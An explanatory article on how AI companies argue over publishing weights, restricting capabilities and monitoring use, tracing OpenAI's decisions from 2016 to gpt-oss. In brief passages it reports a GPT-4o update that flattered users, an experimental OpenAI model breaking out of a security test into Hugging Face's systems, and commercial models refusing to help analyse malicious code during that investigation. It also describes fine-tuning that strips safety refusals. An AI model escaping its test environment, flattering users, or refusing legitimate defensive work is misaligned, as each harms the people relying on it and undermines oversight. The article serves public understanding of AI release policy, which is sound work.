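# Disputes inside AI companies over open release, capability restriction and monitoring

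## What AI companies argue about when they argue about release

A company that has trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model can keep it to itself, let people use it over the internet, or publish the files so that anyone can download and run them. Employees and executives at the same company often disagree about which option to choose, which of the model's abilities to remove or limit, and how closely to watch what users do with it. The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all faced these questions, as have Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

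### Weights

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust billions of them until the model's answers become useful. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and can change it by training it further, which is called fine-tuning.

OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has about 117 billion weights, fills a file of roughly 61 gigabytes and runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of chip time, but anyone can copy it by downloading the file.

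### From unpublished to open

Companies have several options between keeping a model secret and giving it away. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts five years of model releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, uses a similar scale. The table below draws on both and gives limited release a separate row.

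| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | Nothing; they may not know the model exists | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| Limited release | Selected partners or vetted users can use the model | Who gets in, and usually how they use it | Anthropic's Mythos |
| Hosted access through an app | Type requests and read the answers | Access, safeguards, updates and records of use | Midjourney v7 |
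| Hosted access through an API | Build the model into other software; sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's servers | The same | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Open release of weights | Download, run and modify the model | Nothing, once someone has a copy | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Open release with data and code | Study and repeat the training as well | Nothing, apart from any licence terms | BLOOM |

With hosted access, the weights stay on servers the developer controls. A user sends a request through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests automatically, and receives only the answer.

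A limited release restricts who gets a model. For example, Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic held Mythos back from the public because of concerns about its hacking ability. In a staged release, the developer releases a model in steps, by size or by group of users, and watches for harm before taking the next step, as OpenAI did with its GPT-2 language model in 2019.

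Either plan can fail if the weights leak early. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. Solaiman considers limits on downloadable models unreliable because people who receive the files can pass them on. Such limits still deter some people, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing them.

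People often call open release "open source", usually inaccurately. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for models published with their training data and code as well as their weights. Few prominent models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Licences can also restrict what people may do with published weights, as Meta's does for its Llama models.

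Of the 96 models that the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) was tracking in September 2026, 51% were open in some fashion. Companies rarely settle permanently on one form of release. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2, withheld the weights of its successor GPT-3, and returned to open release with gpt-oss in 2025. Meta moved from the open Llama to the closed Muse Spark, then promised to open Muse Spark but had not done so by early September 2026. Companies therefore argue about release again with each new model, and staff who were overruled before may get their way.

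### Four decisions that people run together

A developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, whether to publish the research, whether to restrict a capability, and whether to monitor use. Much of the confusion about release comes from treating these decisions as a single yes-or-no question. The answers can differ widely, even for one model. Suppose that an invented model, Heron, writes software well and is also good at finding security holes in other people's software.

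The company could publish Heron's weights and say almost nothing about how it made them. OpenAI came fairly close to this with gpt-oss, describing the models' design in detail but covering the training data in a few lines. Or the company could publish a full paper on Heron's training and keep the weights on its own servers. Solaiman points out that papers and training code make it easier for others to build a similar model, and that companies withhold them for competitive reasons as well as for fear of misuse. An employee who objects to publishing the weights may have no objection to the paper, since a reader would still have to pay to train a model.

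Whether to restrict Heron's hacking ability is a separate question. The company could impose a capability restriction by stripping attack code out of the training data, training Heron to refuse certain requests, or leaving the ability intact but offering it only to security firms it has vetted. A contract that forbids customers to attack anyone is a use restriction, and it leaves Heron just as able to help with an attack. A company can restrict a model's capabilities and still publish its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss after filtering hazardous biological material out of the training data.

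The remaining dispute is over monitoring. If Heron runs on the company's servers, the company has several options for usage monitoring. It can scan every conversation, look only at those that an automated filter flags, or promise business customers that it will keep no records. The company might also use model monitoring, which means checking Heron's own actions and written reasoning for misbehaviour, especially when Heron works for hours without supervision. Someone can favour model monitoring while disliking the idea of staff reading what users type.

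Two engineers might agree that Heron's weights should stay private but disagree about whether anyone should read users' conversations. A third might want to publish the weights so that users could run Heron on their own machines and keep their data private.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The four decisions are separate, but the decision to publish a model's weights constrains the others. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can change its mind about almost everything. Researchers call this arrangement structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists enforcing rules, monitoring use and revoking access as powers it gives the developer. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses these powers over every copy that someone else holds.

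In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT users did not have to do anything to get the restored version.

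In April 2024 a group of Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM 2, then took them down a few hours later because they had skipped a test for toxic output that Microsoft required before release. In an explanation reproduced by Android Authority, the researchers wrote that they were "unfamiliar with the new release process". 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it elsewhere. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media. The missing test may have mattered little for this model, but Microsoft could no longer withhold the weights if the model failed it.

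Monitoring depends on hosting in the same way. In comments to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using its GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 models. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without using its systems. OpenAI sells hosted access, so it had a commercial interest in making this argument, but the reasoning still holds.

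Anyone with published weights can also undo the developer's safety work, by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing or by deleting the code that filters its answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such safeguards as "relatively easy to remove". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leaving dangerous material out of the training data is ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences that developers add afterwards, but it may also remove some useful abilities. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability.

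The contrast between hosted and published models is not absolute. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down copies of a published model, which stops many casual users but not determined ones. Closed weights can be stolen. No case had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises doubts about whether AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

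Control can also hinder people with good reasons to use a model. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

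People on different sides mostly accept these technical facts. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that open models are very hard to guard or monitor and that nobody can withdraw them. But he opposed banning them, called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asked for the same safety tests for open and closed models. The harder disagreement is over how dangerous a given model is, and how much weight to give its benefits when deciding on a release that the company cannot reverse.

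### Who takes part inside a company

Several groups usually have a say in a release. Researchers design and train the model and are responsible for its quality and for the papers about it. Safety staff test it for dangerous abilities and build safeguards. Product teams are responsible for what customers get and when. Lawyers handle licences, contracts, privacy and liability, while policy staff write the rules for users and speak to governments. Executives weigh the competing advice and are responsible for the company's finances. The board oversees the executives and, in most companies, can replace the chief executive. Some developers also have a standing committee that reviews safety tests before a launch.

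A person's department does not reliably predict their opinion. A safety researcher may want open weights so that outsiders can look for flaws. A product manager may want them because other firms will then build on the model. OpenAI, in its 2024 comments, named brand, recruiting and a following among developers as reasons companies publish. Monitoring can divide a single team because it catches abuse but may also drive away customers who handle confidential material.

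Some arguments about release concern how much weight to give testers' impressions, rather than large principles. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update on the basis of the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

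### How outsiders learn about these arguments

Most of these arguments take place in private. Outsiders learn about them largely from court exhibits, leaks, open letters and official documents, each of which can mislead in a different way.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over emails that the writers never expected strangers to read, so court exhibits are often the best record of what people told one another at the time. But lawyers file the messages that help their client. The writer of an email may also have been thinking aloud, or have taken a position they dropped a week later.

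The source of a leak chooses what to disclose, often anonymously and sometimes with a grudge or a financial stake. Readers may see two paragraphs of a long document and have no way to check the rest. A leaked account deserves more trust when a second person or a document confirms it. A company's denial needs the same scrutiny, because the company has an interest too.

The positions people sign in open letters may differ from what they do at work. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24, is part of a campaign led by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to persuade the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that Google and OpenAI signed it even though both depend on selling access to closed models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests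 that Nvidia gains when many firms train models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, disclosed that job and deliberately left Google out of the discussion.

Letters from employees are more informative about opinion inside companies, but they are hard to interpret as polls. Willison (2026) reported that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which was published four days after the letter on open weights. The total does not show how many colleagues read the letter and disagreed, or agreed but preferred not to sign.

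Official documents include the model cards that accompany releases, companies' accounts of their own mistakes, and safety frameworks, which are published rules linking a model's measured capabilities to the safeguards it needs. A framework is good evidence of what a company has committed to do, but, as Zhang notes, it is unclear whether the company would keep to it under pressure. Companies also revise their frameworks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, requires signatories to state who is responsible for managing risk and to explain each change to their framework. This makes it easier to find out which rules applied on the day of a disputed release.

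Companies' accounts of their own mistakes need a different kind of care. OpenAI had little reason to invent its admission that it overrode testers' doubts about GPT-4o, so that part is believable. But OpenAI wrote the account afterward and chose what to include, and it did not say how many testers had objected or who made the final decision to launch.

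## The safety argument for keeping weights private

The argument that some AI is too dangerous to publish predates the models people now apply it to. OpenAI's founders discussed it by email three weeks after announcing the company in December 2015, while publicly promising to give their work away.

### The emails of January 2, 2016

OpenAI began as a non-profit research lab with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Altman told an interviewer at the launch that whatever the lab developed would "be available to everyone". The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the interview in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and argued that the benefits of openness did not justify the risk. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who spends years testing an AI before switching it on, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first and so has less work to do. If Dr. Good publishes each discovery,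 Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch on an untested machine while Dr. Good is still checking.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay on January 2, 2016. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the message from the court file of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". DeepMind was competing with OpenAI for staff at the time, so the warning served his interests, though it could still be right.

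Musk forwarded the message to three colleagues within minutes. One of them, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, replied with a summary of Alexander's argument and a conclusion of his own. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI may at some point start to improve very fast, which Alexander and Sutskever called a "hard takeoff".
2. A safe AI may be harder to build than an unsafe one.
3. If OpenAI publishes everything, someone unscrupulous with enough hardware can build the unsafe one.
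4. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it gets closer to building such an AI.

Sutskever stated the first two steps as conditions and did not estimate how likely they were. He added that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied only "Yup" five minutes later, according to the timestamps in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

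One word is weak evidence of what Musk had agreed to, but other messages in the email archives support the same conclusion. In November 2015 Altman had proposed requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 Musk also approved co-founder Greg Brockman's draft reply to *Wired* magazine, which said that giving away research was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

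The emails became public because Musk sued. OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's words and Musk's "Yup" to show that Musk had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing the most advanced AI. In the main text, it ended the quotation just before the clause about recruitment. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer told jurors that there was no record of a promise to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI's founding charter required it to open-source its technology (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). The jury found that Musk had sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*), so its verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had such an obligation.

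### Objections to the premises

The argument depends less on its first premise, a sudden leap in ability, than it did in 2016. AI has improved quickly, but in steps that outsiders could follow. OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that it now saw progress as continuous, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). Alexander returned to the subject in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* and estimated that the best open-weight model was about six months behind the best closed one. He argued that if the closed models reliably act as people intend and the open ones do not, the closed models themselves will have those six months to warn people and plan a response.

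But the case for withholding weights doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI capabilities, because fraudsters and hackers can do harm with a published model however gradually its abilities developed. Most people who now argue for private weights worry about this kind of misuse at least as much as about an AI escaping human control.

The objection that private weights concentrate power is stronger if AI advances gradually. If a few companies hold all the weights during that time, they decide who may use AI and on what terms. Altman argued in 2015 that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. Sutskever accepted part of the objection in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), where he said the reason to want open models is to prevent concentration of power. Alexander's 2015 essay had replied that governments can break up monopolies, and that rich people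 having better software is a minor harm compared with human extinction. By August 2026 Alexander took the objection more seriously, writing that open weights could separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs".

This objection is compatible with Sutskever's reasoning but adds a risk missing from it, which also grows with capability. A model powerful enough to be dangerous in a criminal's hands also gives great power to whoever keeps it private, so people can agree that a model is very capable and still disagree about whether to publish it.

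The usual reply to the second premise is that openness makes safe AI easier to build, because thousands of outsiders can look for faults. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI made this case in 2019 with Grover, a model that wrote fake news. Its largest version could also recognise text from Grover models with 92% accuracy, and they argued that releasing such generators would help defenders. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) replied for OpenAI that release also makes misuse possible and that no defence is perfect. OpenAI had built a detector from a different, smaller model that could recognise GPT-2's text with about 95% accuracy. The detector had to be trained on many samples of that text, which OpenAI could share without the weights. Outsiders can therefore do some safety research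 without the weights, though they cannot examine how a model works inside or test how retraining changes it.

The second premise has held up best for retraining. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI staff later tried to remove gpt-oss's safety training and brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without damaging its general abilities. Someone can turn a published safe model into an unsafe one for a small fraction of what the original cost to make.

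Alexander has partly withdrawn the third premise. In the 2015 essay, Alexander assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could run a leading lab. Building a leading model turned out to take enormous computing power as well. Alexander wrote in the 2026 essay that people with open weights can use a model but cannot improve it. That is slightly overstated, since they can fine-tune it, but they cannot make it better than the leading companies' next model. Publishing weights today gives a bad actor one finished model, which is much less than Sutskever feared in his email.

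The third premise also assumes that the bad actor can't get a similar model elsewhere. If a rival is about to publish one, withholding a model only delays access, as OpenAI found in 2019.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a text generator that could continue any passage for several paragraphs. OpenAI staff played with it through the second half of 2018 and disagreed about how worried to be. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis that draws on anonymous interviews, Shevlane quotes a senior employee under the name Cameron, who recalled asking colleagues whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. Cameron said, "Generally, I think people were pretty confused, including us." Many people were alarmed by the samples, and some urged OpenAI not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November.

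Cameron also told Shevlane about two motives that had little to do with GPT-2's own dangers. Some staff wanted to set a precedent because they expected later models to be much more dangerous and thought the field should start practising restraint while restraint still looked like a joke. OpenAI also wanted to frame the discussion before a competitor released something similar in the ordinary way, after a Google blog post in January 2019 mentioned generating realistic long articles.

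On February 14, 2019, OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version and a paper, but withheld the training data and training code. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". In May it switched to a staged release.

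| Release in 2019 | Number of weights | Credibility of its text, out of 10 | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Samples from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | A report and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A detector for GPT-2 text |

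The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four outside groups that studied the larger models before their release. In an earlier Cornell test that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked the best GPT-2 samples, so the model's unselected output was less convincing. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

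While this research went on, OpenAI watched online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no direct misuse and only a handful of explicit plans. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the talk, which had faded by mid-May. They warned that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. In its final release post, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

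By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show that they could. Hugging Face and Grover's developers followed OpenAI's example and held back their larger models, but one group's release was enough to make a comparable model public. OpenAI therefore delayed access by closer to six months than the nine its staged release took. By November others had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete test case.

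Critics attacked both the decision and the way OpenAI made it. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists but not to academics, and had published a list of dangers without rigorously assessing them. It wanted outside researchers to have a say in such decisions. Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that a tool for deceiving people loses most of its power once everyone knows about it, as happened with Photoshop. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

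Six years later OpenAI adopted some of this criticism. Nolan reported that a company post in March 2025 described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" by people who expected AI to arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, replied that "none of it" had rested on that expectation. He called the staged release fully consistent with OpenAI's later practice of releasing models step by step and learning from each one. He also thought the post set a burden of proof that would require staff to have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone listened. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

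The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the motive. They discuss spam, fake news and impersonation, but don't mention a sudden leap. They also support the critics on the danger, since nobody found the harm that OpenAI had feared. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay by Jack Clark, who also worked at OpenAI at the time and is now at Anthropic. Clark compared the decision to investing, where it is much easier to be right about what will happen than about when. By then, Willison noted, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20.

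### GPT-3 and the API

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, rather than repeating the staged release, and gave three reasons for not publishing the weights (OpenAI, 2020). Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that only big companies could have run them, so a hosted service would reach more people. And OpenAI could respond to misuse of the API, whereas it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful applications.

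OpenAI openly gave money as its first reason for keeping the weights private. Its second reason, that few people could afford to run the model, held in 2020 but has weakened now that OpenAI's own gpt-oss runs on a single data-centre chip. This reason also counts partly against the safety case, because most criminals would have found the model hard to use too.

The third reason concerns what safety staff had to predict. Before releasing GPT-2, they had to guess how people might misuse it. With the API, they could start with a small group of customers, review each application before it went live, and cut off anyone who used the model for spam or harassment. After about two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. This is a good argument for hosted access while a model's dangers are unknown. It also casts doubt on the forecasts that a developer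 must rely on when deciding whether to publish weights.

By 2023 Sutskever, now OpenAI's chief scientist, was rejecting openness more bluntly than in 2016. Asked why the company had stopped sharing its research, he told The Verge, in an interview that downes.ca quotes, "Flat out, we were wrong." In the Stanford eCorner talk, he said open-sourcing was "a great thing" for less capable models but would become obviously irresponsible at some higher level of capability, which people could debate. When the interviewer asked whether safety had driven OpenAI to close its models, he said they were not yet capable enough for that and the field was in a "competitive phase". He sincerely held the safety argument as a view about the future, but said it did not explain what OpenAI was doing at the time.

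### The return to open weights

If open release is right for models below some level of capability, OpenAI could publish a model it had shown to be below that level. Around the start of February 2025, Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. He did not name the colleagues who disagreed or explain their reasons.

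Altman announced an open-weight model in March 2025 and postponed it twice. In June he said the researchers had found something unexpected that was worth waiting for. In July he said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were released. The company released the model, gpt-oss, in August.

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, described the tests that contributed to the decision. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, but a determined attacker would retrain the model first. So the researchers fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

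They first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Then they tried to improve its skills in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist problems. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions and kept the hardest set for the final test. They compared the results with three leading open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

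The retraining improved the biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's four tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

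More training on hacking barely changed the hacking results. Every model failed every task in simulated computer networks unless the researchers gave it hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest puzzles to solve three-quarters of them. Most failures came from general weaknesses that the extra training did not fix, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach.

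This was a far more serious assessment than the list of dangers OpenAI had published with GPT-2, and it addresses much of the EFF's 2019 complaint. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge most of its weaknesses. Their training sets were small and their software tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They retrained gpt-oss but not the three rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably is. OpenAI had also roughly halved the share of several biological datasets in the model's training. The researchers found no sign that this had lowered its biology scores, and suggested that an attacker might therefore gain little by adding the material back.

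Another weakness is that the tests covered the retraining methods of mid-2025, but people will still have the released weights when better methods exist.

### How marginal risk depends on what is already public

OpenAI gave two grounds for calling the release safe. Even the retrained model stayed below "High", which is a judgement about absolute risk. It was also not much more capable than models anyone could already download, which is a judgement about marginal risk, or how much more harm is expected if the developer publishes the model than if it does not. The harm expected without publication includes what people can already do with existing tools and other models, so the estimate of marginal risk can change while the model stays the same.

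The table below applies the test to the biology results for gpt-oss, using four different assumptions about what attackers already have.

| What attackers already have | How the retrained gpt-oss compares | What publishing it adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted o3, with its safeguards evaded | About equal on the outside tests, slightly behind on most of OpenAI's own | Very little new ability, but freedom from monitoring |
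| The leading open-weight models of mid-2025 | Equal or slightly ahead | A little |
| No open-weight model of similar ability | Far ahead | Most of what the model can do |
| The leading open-weight models of August 2026 | Probably well behind | Almost nothing |

Wallace and colleagues tested the first two cases. The third describes what OpenAI would have faced if DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba had kept their weights private. The last is an inference from Alexander's estimate that open models trail closed ones by about six months, which would mean open models passed o3 long before August 2026.

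The first row needs the most caution. An attacker who tricks o3 into helping is still using OpenAI's servers, so the company can cut them off. Treating a hosted model as something attackers already have therefore understates what an open release gives them.

The second row is the fairest comparison for gpt-oss, and it supports OpenAI's decision. It also means that Chinese companies had strongly influenced what OpenAI could safely publish. A more exact form of the objection about rivals is that if others have already published equally dangerous weights, withholding one more set protects almost nobody and still deprives honest users of a tool.

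Repeated use of the marginal risk test can lead to a level of danger that nobody would have chosen. Suppose the best public model scores 50 on some scale of danger, and serious harm becomes likely at 75. Several companies release models in turn, each scoring 3 points higher than the best model already available. Each company can truthfully call its marginal risk small, but the eighth release brings the public level to 74 and the ninth takes it to 77. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and say developers should also consider absolute risk to avoid such a series.

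OpenAI had reasoned this way in 2019, on a small scale and with its own models as the baseline. One reason it gave for publishing the largest GPT-2 was that readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the version released three months earlier. The credibility score rose little between those two versions, from 6.72 to 6.91, but the rise from the May model was more than four times as large.

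For gpt-oss the absolute and marginal tests agreed, which made the decision easier. They will conflict when a rival publishes a model above the "High" threshold and OpenAI has a similar one ready. The marginal test would then favour publishing, since a similarly dangerous model is already public, while the absolute test would forbid it. People who worry more about concentration of power, or who put more value on outside scrutiny, will tend to follow the marginal test. Those who expect each additional dangerous model to reach new attackers, or to be easier to misuse, will follow the absolute test.

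That conflict may come soon. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace, and that developers would need new ways to stop people from retraining models to cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI signed the industry letter in support of open weights. By signing, OpenAI committed to a position on government policy but not to publishing any particular model. A month later Alexander wrote that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

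## Commercial and strategic reasons for opening or closing

On October 1, 2022, Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board about giving away a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 and small enough to run on a home computer. He wanted to release it "soon, before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had published the weights of Stable Diffusion that August. Altman wrote that the release would help discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) reproduced the passage from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

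In the passage, Altman treated open release as a way to compete. He did not mention the risk of misuse, which had been one of OpenAI's reasons for keeping GPT-3's own weights private.

An AI company can make it harder for competitors to raise money by releasing a model for free. Suppose a start-up asks investors for $50 million to train a model comparable to GPT-3. If anyone could download such a model from OpenAI for free, the start-up would have little to sell and investors would have little reason to fund it. OpenAI would lose some GPT-3 sales but keep the customers who wanted something better, so the strategy works best for a company that also has a stronger model to sell.

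Altman did not mention a safety motive, though he was writing to the board of a non-profit with a safety mission and had good reason to mention one if he had it. He may still have had one, since someone who feared careless developers might also want fewer of them, and might see a free model from OpenAI as a way to reduce their number. He also described "extensive discussions" and wrote "we think", which suggests that other people at OpenAI shared his view. OpenAI published no new open-weight language model until gpt-oss, almost three years later.

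Sutskever had "early concerns" about treating open-source AI as a "side show", according to a copy on techyes of Heath's (2026) column, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The column presents highlights from thousands of pages of evidence unsealed that January, and it discusses Sutskever's concerns alongside the worries of OpenAI's leaders in 2022. This wording suggests that he thought the company was paying open-source AI too little attention. He may have wanted OpenAI to publish more, or to compete harder with those who did, but the quoted phrase is too short to show which. It could also be a later recollection, because the evidence included depositions from 2025 as well as documents from the time.

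### What a company gains by publishing weights

Adoption is a more common business reason for open release than weakening rivals. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, seven hosting companies offered the model on the first day, and it ran on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Developers who build products on the model learn Meta's tools and have a reason to try its next model.

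An American company may not need the best open model to win a large following. Lambert (2026) finds in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Western open-weight models attract far more use than Chinese models of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models are usually released first. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants it to stay centred in the United States. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang also expects developers in China to use the model and regards that as a good result.

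Publishing can also bring in improvements that the company does not pay for. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in 2024 that Meta would gain from what other people invented with its models. The benefit is largest for a company that runs its own models on a huge scale. If outside programmers find a way to make a model run 3% faster, a company that spends $1 billion a year running it saves roughly $30 million, while one that runs it for only a few customers saves almost nothing.

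Openness helps with hiring too, because researchers build their reputations on work that others can see. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* called OpenAI's early openness mostly a recruiting tactic, based on Sutskever's 2016 email. But Sutskever did not discuss in that email why the founders had chosen openness.

European law adds a smaller incentive to open models. Under the EU's AI Act, open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some paperwork, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the exemption doesn't cover models classed as carrying systemic risk. A company can therefore save some effort by opening a modest model, but not one of its best. A model released under a licence with commercial restrictions, such as Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, probably would not qualify either.

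### What a company gains by keeping them

The main commercial reason to keep weights private is to avoid price competition from other hosts. A company might spend $1 on computing to answer a batch of requests and charge $5, with the remaining $4 going towards the cost of training the model. If it publishes the weights, a rival host with the same computing costs can charge $1.50 for the same requests, because it has no training costs to recover. The company must then match that price, and its margin falls from $4 to 50 cents.

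Keeping weights private also protects technical secrets. Anyone who downloads a model can study its structure and measure how it behaves, which helps a competitor work out what the developer did differently. Keeping the weights on a server prevents this, as well as exact copying, but a rival can still imitate the model by training another on its answers, a practice called distillation. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta trained its small open model, Glimmer, this way, using data generated by its own closed models.

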